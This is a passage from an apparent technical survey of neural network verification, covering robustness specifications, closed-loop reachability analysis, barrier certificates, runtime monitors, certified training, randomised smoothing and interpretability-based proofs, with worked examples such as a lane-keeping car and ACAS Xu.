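The distance network from the earlier sections, which computes the difference between x1 and x2, satisfies this for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, because each of its two inputs can change the output by at most 0.1. The formula limits how much a number can change, rather than requiring nearby inputs to get the same class. No classifier that gives more than one answer could always meet that stricter requirement, because inputs on either side of the boundary between two classes can be arbitrarily close together. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a variant for classifiers that allows nearby inputs to get different classes only near the boundary.

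To prove global robustness, a verifier must compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU neurons, and cover the whole input range, where far fewer neurons are always on or always off. In 2017, Reluplex could do this only for small networks. The tool by Fukuda and colleagues tracks the difference between the two copies of each neuron and splits cases by the sign of that difference. On 817 problems, it solved more than the methods they compared it with, but it is incomplete and can raise false alarms.

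Other properties of this kind compare different networks or ordered inputs:

| Property | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | \|f(x) − g(x)\| ≤ δ for every allowed x | A network and its quantised version |
| Monotonicity | x ≤ x' implies f(x) ≤ f(x') | A network that estimates how many records a database query will return |

Widening a database query cannot reduce the number of records it returns, so an engineer can require a network's estimates of that number to be monotonic without knowing the correct number for any query. An engineer can also require two networks to be equivalent without knowing the correct outputs, but equivalent networks can both be wrong.

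### Object detection and text

An object detector returns many boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score, so "the same answer" needs a new definition. In the competition's benchmark, described by Ladner and colleagues, a small detector divides the image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes for each, 845 in all. The property requires only that, after any permitted change to the image, at least one box still detects the same object with enough confidence, so the other 844 may report objects that aren't there.

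Small changes are hard to define for text. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase may share no words with the original. One of the competition's two text classifiers has to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark uses variants of each such question with the same meaning, generated by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another model turns every variant into an embedding of 30 numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.

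The box only approximates the set of sentences with the same meaning. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 30, and two variants had the embeddings (0.1, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.2). The box would also contain (0.3, 0.8), which may belong to no sentence or to one with a different meaning. The box may also leave out paraphrases that nobody generated. α,β-CROWN refuted most of the properties in this benchmark, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that need not be the embedding of any sentence.

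### Robust and wrong

A proof of local robustness covers the neighbourhood of one chosen example. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers usually care about all the "relevant" neighbourhoods, and speeds up the work by verifying similar ones together. But even proofs for every training image may not cover the next image the network receives. Geng and colleagues found that the verifiable neighbourhoods of the training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contained 0% of the test images. In one example, an image only 0.2 away from a training image of a 1 makes the network answer 8, so the verifiable radius there must be below 0.2, but a test image of another handwritten 1 is much farther away.

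A larger radius would cover more images, but it can make the specification impossible to satisfy. At a radius of 0.5, the neighbourhood of every 3 and every 5 includes the same uniform grey image, because no pixel is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. No classifier can label that image both 3 and 5, so none can be robust around both digits.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that the problem starts at smaller radii. They took a digit recogniser that had been proved to classify 87% of the test images correctly and robustly at a radius of 0.4, and altered 100 test images within that radius so that people would see a different digit. In one version, an automatic method searched for a similar image of another digit and moved the original towards it. In a second version, people made the changes by hand. A new digit counted only if at least 70% of the human judges agreed on it.

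| Radius 0.4 | People saw a different digit | Network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic changes | 37% | 60% |
| Changes by hand | 88% | 12% |

The proofs correctly guaranteed that the network would keep its original answer, and it did so even when the image had been changed from a 3 to a 5. Networks that were more robust to small changes disagreed with people more often on such images.

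Training may reduce both kinds of error. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of altered image when a network trains on them at the same time. For photographs, the opposite problem, a radius that is too small, is more common. The radius for the competition's vision transformers, for example, is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. People would hardly notice such a change, so the label stays right, but the neighbourhood contains almost none of the other photographs that a camera might take.

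A better distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. Suppose that under some distance, every image of a digit were closer to all other images of that digit than to an image of any other digit. Then a classifier could store one example of each digit and label every new image correctly by picking the nearest example.

### The inputs that matter

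An image of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each can take about 10^1888 forms, and nearly all of them look like static. A digit recogniser need not give any particular answer for static. Researchers call the inputs that a network will receive in operation the data manifold, which is usually a tiny part of all possible inputs. Ideally, a specification would begin "for every x on the data manifold".

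Cordeiro and colleagues explain that it usually can't, because the manifold has no precise mathematical definition. Deciding whether a list of brightness values belongs to it would require a formula for everything a camera could photograph on a road, including roads not yet built. The common substitute is the set of small neighbourhoods around the training examples, which left out all the MNIST test images.

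Some researchers use a second network to describe the inputs. In one competition benchmark, this network is a generator that takes a distance and four other numbers and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier checks that the network under test estimates nearly the same distance from every image that the generator can draw from a small range of those five numbers. This precondition is precise, but it is also learned, and nobody has proved that the generator draws what a real camera would see.

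Geng and colleagues instead use patterns of neuron activity in the network under test. For each digit, they record which neurons are on, and which are off, for nearly all training images of that digit. They then try to prove that the network classifies every input with this pattern as that digit. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of the MNIST test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns with as few neurons as possible, since these cover more inputs.

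This greatly improves coverage, but part of the specification now comes from the network under test. The loosest pattern for 0 matched 967 of the 980 test images of a 0, and also 20 images of other digits. If a verifier proved that the network answers 0 for every input with this pattern, it would prove that the network misclassifies those 20 images. A stricter pattern matched only one image of another digit, but missed about a fifth of the zeros.

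### Languages for writing specifications

Writing a property for a verifier can be laborious even when its meaning is clear. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the verifiers' common input language, the one-line formula for local robustness takes a couple of thousand lines for a single small image, because every pixel needs its own limits. The language also has no way to refer to a data set. CAISAR and Vehicle let people write the property once, at a higher level. This is the core of a robustness specification in Vehicle, slightly simplified:

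```
robust label image =
    forall change .
        boundedByEpsilon change and validImage (image + change)
        => advises label (image + change)
```

The user defines each of these names separately. For instance, "validImage" requires every pixel to be between 0 and 1, and "advises" means the given label has the highest score. Other lines declare the network and the data set, and Vehicle produces one property for each image in the set. The size of a tensor is part of its type, so Vehicle can reject a size mismatch between an image and a network before any verifier runs.

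CAISAR extends Why3's language, WhyML. Its users can name several networks in one property, for instance to require that the outputs of two networks differ by at most 0.125 whenever all five inputs lie between 0 and 1. Most network verifiers cannot take such a property directly, so CAISAR builds parts of the specification into the network and gives the verifier this larger network with a simple condition on its outputs. CAISAR works with nine verifiers. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Vehicle supports far fewer but can pass proved properties on to a proof about a larger program. They consider CAISAR's types less expressive than Vehicle's because CAISAR's cannot include the dimensions of an input.

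VNN-LIB 2.0 has since added support for properties that involve several networks. None of these languages helps define when an image shows a pedestrian. A user can write "showsPedestrian image" in Vehicle, but somebody still has to define `showsPedestrian`.

### What partial properties can catch

Verifying a network can be useful even without a full specification, because checking a partial property can still expose a real fault or rule one out. ACAS Xu provides examples of both.

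The eighth property checked with Reluplex concerns an intruder at a safe vertical distance when the previous advice was "weak left". The network should either repeat that advice or indicate that the conflict is over. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. The old lookup table had a different output for that input, so the network was at fault, and its developers planned to retrain it. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, which Reluplex confirmed. But simulations could not have proved the third property, because even the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work leave gaps between the tested inputs.

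A counterexample can also show that the property is wrong. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the developers decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even if the intruder is distant. The competition still uses this property, so most of the counterexamples verifiers found for ACAS Xu in 2026 are probably harmless.

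For ACAS Xu, engineers could resolve such cases by consulting the lookup table and considering what the advice was for. When an image classifier violates a property, there is usually no such table, so someone has to judge the violation by looking at the image.

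## A network inside a larger system

The third ACAS Xu property is about the scores a network gives. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on what the pilot does with the advice and where both aircraft are a second later. To prove anything about collisions, engineers have to connect the network's property to the program around it, and the program to the physical world.

### From the network to the program

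Cordeiro and colleagues write such a program as s(u∘f∘e). Here f is the network, e converts real-world quantities into the network's input numbers, u converts its output back, and s is the rest of the program. They divide the proof into three lemmas:

```
Ξ(f)                                   the network has property Ξ
for all g:  Ξ(g) implies Φ(u∘g∘e)      with its conversions, it then has property Φ
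for all h:  Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h))       the whole program then has property Ψ
```

Suppose a car has to stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. Once a second, a program measures the car's offset x in metres, and the network chooses a sideways shift. The wind adds a drift of at most 0.5 metres, so the next offset is x + shift + drift. The network works on a smaller scale, so e divides the offset by 2 and u multiplies the output by 2. The three properties could be:

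```
Ξ:  -0.5 <= z <= 0.5   implies   -0.25 <= z + f(z) <= 0.25
Φ:  -1 <= x <= 1       implies   -0.5 <= x + shift <= 0.5
Ψ:  a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre
    is within 1 metre of it after every second
```

A network verifier can prove Ξ. Doubling every number then gives Φ. For Ψ, suppose the offset is at most 1 metre. The network reduces it to at most 0.5 metres and the wind adds at most 0.5, so the next offset is also at most 1 metre. This is a proof by induction over time, which network verifiers do not perform. The lemmas that link the properties apply to every network, so retraining this one requires a new proof only of Ξ.

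The conversions cause a difficulty that Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Ψ is about offsets, roads and switches, while Ξ can only be about lists of numbers. Suppose the network also receives the answer to "Is the road wet?", with 0 for no and 1 for yes. An exact query would require this input to be 0 or 1, but every such input doubles the number of cases. Most users therefore let the input take any value from 0 to 1, including meaningless values such as 0.5. A proof for the whole range is still valid for 0 and 1, but the verifier may instead return a counterexample at 0.5. The user then has no proof, even though the property may well hold for both 0 and 1.

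Errors in the conversions are worse. If the specification divides offsets by 2 and the deployed program divides them by 20, Ξ can be true and the car can still leave its lane. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore want users to define e and u in the specification and a compiler to derive Ξ. In 2025 they knew of only one attempt at this, Vehicle. It produces queries for a network verifier and a statement of Φ for the proof assistant Agda, where the user can define s and prove Ψ, including the induction. Agda accepts Φ without repeating the verifier's work, so both the verifier and Vehicle's translation are part of the trusted base.

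### One step of reachability analysis

The lane example is easy because a simple bound on one step is enough. For most controllers nobody knows such a bound in advance. Closed-loop verification starts instead from the network and a model of the system it steers, which control engineers call the plant. The specification is then about the plant's states, as *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains. Every output of the network changes the plant and therefore the network's next input. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use this formula for one step, here with N for the network:

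```
next x  =  x + ( F(x) + B·N(x) + ε )·δ
```

F describes how the state x changes by itself, B describes how the network's commands affect it, ε is a disturbance within known limits, and δ is the length of the step.

Reachability analysis begins with the set of all allowed starting states. It computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, uses that as the starting set for the next step, and continues up to some time limit. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to that limit. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the computed sets may be larger than the true ones.

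They can become much larger. Take the lane again, without wind, and a network that always steers half of the way back:

```
shift = ReLU(-x)/2 - ReLU(x)/2
```

The offset halves every second. But suppose a tool first bounds the network's output and then adds the result to x. For x between −1 and 1, the shift is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the tool computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next offset. This range is too wide because the calculation ignores that the network steers left when the car is on the right.

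| Seconds | True offset, at most | Computed offset, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.375 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

Each step starts from the previous over-estimate and enlarges it by half. Linear bound propagation avoids this here because it describes the shift in terms of x. With well-chosen slopes, it gives x + shift ≤ 1/4 + x/4, which is at most 0.5, the true maximum.

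Another error comes from the shape a tool uses to store sets. If a tool stores every set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the plant turns a square of states by 45 degrees, the smallest box around the result has sides 1.41 times as long. After eight such turns the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long. CORA's zonotopes are more flexible than boxes. Other tools cut the starting set into small pieces and follow each piece separately, which takes a lot of computation when the state has many variables.

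CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, joins the network and the plant over all time steps into one large graph, so that bounds at a late step can still refer to the starting state. It solved 10 of 12 discrete-time test problems, and CORA solved 8. CORA does better on vehicles that turn, and CLIPPER's developers think this is because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes.

### What the tools can prove

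ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools for systems with continuous motion, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, on cruise control, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools needed for some of the proofs.

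| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 411.6 | 134.9 | no proof |
| Same robot, network trained for robustness | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | 4 | no proof | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no proof | no result | no proof |

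For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces. In the docking problem, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft through a formula with squares and square roots. Simulated flights look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows uncontrollably. JuliaReach found a proof only after halving the range of starting speeds.

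These networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than some networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025.

The verdicts also depend on how the benchmark models everything outside the network. VerticalCAS is related to ACAS Xu and advises a pilot to climb or descend. In one test, the pilot's aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another aircraft about 130 feet below. The property to be verified is that their altitudes differ by more than 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds. The pilot can follow most advice with one of three accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the property if the pilot always picks the middle one, but refute it for the same networks if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The full specification allows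 any sequence of choices, but some tools cannot handle that efficiently.

The results also depend on how time is modeled. The pendulum's controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the pendulum is in the required range at the required times. In the version used by the fourth tool, immrax, the controller reacts continuously and the pendulum reaches the range too late. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the plants' continuous motion with a sequence of small jumps. They also list the pendulum property as false, along with two others that tools in ARCH-COMP proved for continuous motion. To find out whether the real pendulum is safe, an engineer therefore has to know which of these models describes it best.

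### A drone shaped like a seed

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, tried the available tools on a problem not designed with those tools in mind. Their drone is a few centimetres wide, glides like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, and steers by moving its centre of mass. The network has only 11 hidden neurons and gives a command every half second. The researchers wanted to prove that, from any starting state, the drone eventually comes close to a straight target path and stays close to it.

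No tool they considered could prove this, so they split the task. They used Vehicle to examine the network alone and find how far above the path the drone must be before the network is certain to pitch it down. This distance was 46 units for an ordinary network and 27 for the best of the specially trained ones. The corresponding distance below the path was 42 units for all the networks. But the drone's horizontal position ranges only from about 0.5 to 42 in the same units, so these guarantees are useless in practice, as Kessler and colleagues acknowledge.

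The CORA analysis included the flight, but only for 20 seconds. It required simplifying the aerodynamic equations, fixing five of the six state variables at the start, splitting the range of starting heights (1.43 to 4.29) into pieces, and computing in steps of 0.01 seconds. Some runs took more than eight hours. With a network trained to withstand small changes to its inputs, the flight provably ended within 2 units of the path. CORA could not show this for the ordinary network, though part of the difference may be that one network imitates its teacher better. The obstacle was the aerodynamics, whose many non-linear terms made the computed sets grow uncontrollably, so a faster network verifier would not have helped much.

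### Certificates for unlimited time

Reachability analysis usually stops at a time limit, and a car that is safe for five seconds may crash in the sixth. For loops in a program, an invariant solves the same problem. Its counterpart for a controlled system is a safety certificate, also known as a barrier function. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, with three things to prove:

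```
start:      x is an allowed starting state   implies   B(x) <= 0
safe:       B(x) <= 0                        implies   x violates no safety constraint
preserved:  B(x) <= 0                        implies   B(next x) <= 0
```

These are the same obligations as for a loop invariant. For the car in its lane, B(x) = |x| − 1 satisfies them. If |x| is at most 1, the next offset is at most |x|/2 + 0.5, which is again at most 1, so B never becomes positive. A network verifier can carry out the proof because |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the small network from the earlier sections.

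B usually has to be positive on some states where nothing has gone wrong yet. A car heading for a wall 5 metres away at 30 metres per second has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. Finding a function that excludes exactly such states is difficult, so researchers often train another network to be B. The verifier then checks B, so a badly trained B only makes the proof fail.

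The network verifiers' competition includes a collection of such problems called cersyve, which Ladner and colleagues describe. It covers nine common control tasks with two to six state variables, and each task has two certificates, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Every file combines the certificate, the controller, the plant and the safety constraints in a single network with at most about 4,000 parameters. The verifier has to prove two inequalities, one for "safe" and one for "preserved", for every state in a bounded region, not only near one example. The number of variables is small because a grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

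A related certificate, called a Lyapunov function, shows that a system settles down. It decreases at every step, as the measure of a terminating loop does. Another benchmark in the competition requires such a proof for a flying quadrotor. To keep the problem within what verifiers handle well, the benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The proof is then about the approximation, and someone must still bound the approximation's error before the proof can apply to the quadrotor.

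### When the input comes from a camera

So far the controller has received the car's offset as a number. If it must instead estimate the offset from a camera image, the model of the plant must include everything the camera might capture. A perception contract avoids this by stating only how wrong the estimate can be, for example "in daylight on a marked road, the estimated offset is within 0.2 metres of the true one". The proof about the car relies on this statement and needs no model of images, just as a proof about a caller relies only on the contract of the procedure it calls.

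Because the contract allows some error in the estimate, the car can tolerate less drift. If the network steers back by half of the estimated offset, an error of 0.2 metres changes the shift by 0.1 metres. The next offset is then at most 0.5 + 0.1 + drift, so the car is safe only if the drift is at most 0.4 metres, instead of 0.5.

Somebody must also show that the camera network meets the contract. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A second network, trained to generate camera images, takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. Connecting it to the controller gives the verifier a single network with four inputs to check, instead of all possible images. The verifier must prove that the steering command always stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear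 formula. A proof about the taxiing aircraft can then use the formula in place of both networks. A proof that relies on a learned generator covers only the images the generator can produce. The alternative is to measure the error on many real images, which gives statistical evidence but not a proof.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

Sometimes engineers can avoid proving anything about the network by adding a monitor, a small program that checks every command before the car carries it out. In the lane example, the monitor could test whether x + shift is between −0.5 and 0.5. If it isn't, the monitor discards the command and uses a simple, verified controller, such as "steer back by half the offset". The car then stays in its lane whatever the network does, and the proof has to cover only the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between them.

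The monitor must act while the fallback can still succeed. If the fallback is to brake at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to take over when an obstacle is 20.25 metres away. A limit of 19 metres would allow a crash. A very cautious limit would make the car brake for obstacles that the network would have steered around. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a different fallback.

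A monitor also depends on its sensors. If it gets the offset from the same faulty camera as the network, it will approve a command that takes the car off the road.

### Assumptions about the world

The proof about the car is a proof about a formula for its next position. It applies to a real car only if several things are true, and some of them can be checked on the road:

| Assumption | In the lane example | A check while driving |
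|---|---|---|
| The start is allowed | The offset is at most 1 metre | Measure it before the network takes over |
| Disturbances are limited | The drift is at most 0.4 metres per second | Compare each new offset with the predicted one |
| The machinery obeys | The car moves as far as commanded | Measure the angle of the wheels |
| The sensors are accurate | The camera is wrong by at most 0.2 metres | Compare it with a different kind of sensor |
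| Commands arrive on time | One command takes effect every second | Use a separate timer |

Suppose the offset is 0.4 metres and the command is a shift of −0.2 metres, so the model predicts an offset of 0.2 metres. If the next offset is 0.9 metres, the drift was 0.7 metres, more than the proof allows, and the monitor should slow the car down or return control to the driver. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) cites work by Mitsch and Platzer, who derive checks of this kind from the verified model and prove them correct.

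Such a check detects a gust only after it has moved the car. At an offset of 0.9, the same drift would already have put the car outside the limit. Measurement errors also make the check less reliable. If each camera reading can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the calculated drift can be wrong by 0.4. A monitor that must never miss a drift above 0.4 would then have to raise the alarm whenever the calculated drift is above zero. The alarm would sound almost constantly, so this car needs a more accurate sensor for its monitor than for its steering.

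Assumptions about people are even harder to check in time. The cruise control proof assumes that the car ahead brakes in a particular way. A radar can detect that it is braking harder, but by then the following car has lost part of its safe distance. The usual remedy is to assume that the other driver does the worst that is physically possible, but a model that is too pessimistic makes the property false, as happened with VerticalCAS when the model allowed the pilot's worst choices. Proposals to prove an AI system safe for the world at large would need many more assumptions of this kind.

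## Changing the network or the guarantee so that proof becomes feasible

A monitor with a fallback controller removes the need to prove anything about the network, but it works only where a simple safe action always exists. Elsewhere, researchers can make the proof easier by training the network so that a verifier's bounds work well on it, replacing it with a simpler program, checking its outputs one at a time, or accepting a guarantee that holds only with some probability.

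### Training with the verifier's bounds

For a network that chooses between two classes, training usually minimises the loss log(1 + e^−m), where m is the lead of the right class over the wrong one. Certified training tries to lower the loss for the worst permitted change to each example. Computing that exactly is as hard as verification, so training programs estimate it from two sides. An attack, which searches step by step for a counterexample, finds a bad neighbour, though perhaps not the worst. Interval propagation gives a number that the lead cannot fall below, though the true minimum may be much higher. For one image, the results might be:

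| | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 2 | 0.13 |
| Worst neighbour that the attack finds | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| True worst neighbour | −3 to 0.5 | 0.47 to 3.05 |
| Interval bound | −3 | 3.05 |

MTL-IBP, a method by De Palma and colleagues, minimises a mixture of the two estimates:

```
loss  =  (1 - α) · attack loss  +  α · interval loss
```

With α = 0.1, the loss for this image is 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 3.05, or about 0.73. The interval term pushes the weights towards values for which intervals are accurate. Intervals gave too high a maximum for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), because its two neurons are never both positive. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(x/2), with x between −1 and 1, they give the exact maximum, because both neurons peak at x = 1.

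Training with tighter bounds, such as those from linear relaxation, consistently produces worse networks than training with looser ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, so it is harder to minimise. The mixture is not a true upper limit on the worst loss, but this doesn't affect soundness because a verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks the finished network separately. However, the training program and the verifier each have their own version of the property, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that the two have differed even for simple robustness.

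Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP. The verifier α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, left 2,994 of 60,000 checks on these classifiers unfinished. Ladner and colleagues give the results for each network.

| Data and radius | Width | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
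| | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier did not finish checking every image for either network. If all the unfinished images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%, so it is not known which network is more robust.

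Certified training makes a network much less accurate. Melis and colleagues trained a network for CIFAR-10 only on attacked images at radius 2/255. It classified 88.67% of the test images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41%, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images. They then trained a second network of the same design, using the interval loss and the first network's scores as targets. It reached 79.21% standard and 65.08% certified accuracy, and withstood the attacks on 68.39% of the images. A user who needs proof therefore gets a less accurate network, and perhaps a slightly less robust one. At radius 8/255, standard accuracy fell from 73.55% to 53.69%. Reducing α recovers some standard accuracy and at first also raises certified accuracy, but below a certain value of α the verifier can prove very little.

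Another option is to change the network's design. SortNet replaces ReLU with operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, so a large enough gap between the top two class scores proves robustness directly. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 40.39% for perturbations up to 8/255, higher than that of any ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, but only 56.94% for perturbations up to 2/255.

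### A decision tree in place of the network

Engineers can also train a simpler controller to imitate a network and deploy only the simpler one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this in 2018 with VIPER, which trains a decision tree. If the tree learns only from states that the network visits, a small error can take it to a state missing from its training data. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the system, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree with these examples added. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have worse consequences.

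For the car in the previous section's lane example, where x is the offset in metres, a tree could be:

```
if x > 0.5         then  shift = -0.5
else if x < -0.5   then  shift =  0.5
else                     shift =  0
```

The proof has three short cases, and in each of them x + shift lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But the proof applies only to the tree, so the tree has to do the steering instead of the network. It also steers more roughly than the network did, since it makes no shift at 0.5 metres and a half-metre shift at 0.51.

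A readable controller is also easier to repair. When the researchers checked a tree for a simplified game of Pong, the solver found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge. They found the faulty decision, added one node to the tree and proved the new version correct. For the full Atari game, they gave the tree a few numbers, such as the ball's position, instead of the screen's pixels. A tree that tested single pixels would be of little use for recognising pedestrians.

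Some networks have learned an algorithm that a short program can express. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for its algorithm. The team then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training set. Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested such a method on 62 simple algorithmic tasks and obtained working programs for 32. When this works, the program replaces the network with no loss, but people could have written programs for these tasks themselves.

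### Checking each output

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in the 1990s, lets an operating system accept code from strangers. The sender attaches a proof that the code reads and writes only the memory it may use. The system quickly checks the proof and rejects the code if the check fails, so it doesn't matter whether the code came from a person or an unreliable neural network.

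In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues similarly trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and give a proof with each answer. For 48 and 18, the answer is 6 and the proof is the equation 6 = 3·18 − 1·48. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger. This proves that the answer is right, but the transformer itself remains unproved and may get the next one wrong.

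The method works for tasks whose results people can define precisely:

| Task | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | The divisor and two multipliers | A few multiplications and divisions |
| School timetable | Times and rooms | Nobody is in two places at once |
| Route under 300 km | The route | Add up the distances |
| Program with a specification | Code and proof | Run a proof checker |
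| Recognising a pedestrian | A label | None |
| Medical advice | Text | None |

To show that a route is the shortest, the system would also need to prove that no other route is shorter, which can be much harder.

Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe AI, wants to use this method for control actions and hardware designs as well as code. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, another commenter describes a limit of the method. Code can come with a proof that it has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But nobody can write a specification that rules out triggering an unknown bug in some database server on the internet through a series of innocent requests without knowing the bug. It would be possible to prove that the program never contacts other computers, but that restriction would make it useless for many tasks.

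### Guarantees that hold with some probability

Randomised smoothing turns a network into a new classifier. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how stable this vote is. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of all possible noisy copies that get the winning answer. If p is above one half, the vote stays the same for every image within a Euclidean distance of

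```
R  =  σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network answers "truck" for all 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph. p may still be below 1, but if it were 0.993 or less, the chance of 1,000 "truck" answers would be at most 0.993^1000, which is less than 0.1%. We can therefore be 99.9% confident that p is above 0.993 and that R is at least 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a distance of only 0.43, so the guarantee covers every such change. Getting 100,000 "truck" answers out of 100,000 would raise this bound on R only to about 1.9.

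This calculation uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. It assumes that the noise is properly random, and in up to 0.1% of cases the certificate may be false. The theorem applies to the vote, so users have to run the network many times for every answer. They also usually lose accuracy, because the network has to classify noisy images.

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee, that a set of answers contains the right one. It takes labelled examples that the network was not trained on, say 999 of them, and uses the network's output to score how badly the right label fits each one. For a new image, it returns every label whose score is no higher than the 900th smallest of these scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the examples, its right label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. The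 set therefore contains the right label with a probability of at least 900/1,000, or 90%.

The guarantee is an average over all images. If 80% of the images come from daytime, the method could be right 98% of the time by day and 58% at night and still meet its guarantee. If half of the images later come from night, its success rate drops to 78%. The theorem does not cover this change because it assumes that new images come from the same source as the old ones.

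### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves how accurate a small transformer is over all its inputs. In the main example, the transformer receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. A computer could prove its accuracy by trying all 64^4 possible lists, about 16.8 million, but that proof is long, and the same approach would be infeasible for larger tasks.

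The researchers shortened the proof by working out how the transformer does the task. It gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. For a given largest number and runner-up, a proof can use the weights to calculate the least attention the largest number can get, whatever the other two numbers are. If that is enough for the transformer to output the largest number, the proof has covered many lists at once. There are only 2,016 pairs of different numbers to check.

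"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests 102 proof strategies on 151 trained transformers. Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds on accuracy, and a more faithful description of the mechanism a network uses gave better ones. The main obstacle is that the real weights deviate from the described mechanism in many small ways, without any pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst for each deviation, and the errors add up.

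Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later studied a slightly harder task, in which networks combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. It applies to the original networks, with no retraining or sampling. But a threefold speed-up on a task with 14,400 inputs is far from what a language model would need, and nobody has a comparable description of how a large model works.

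### Guaranteed Safe AI

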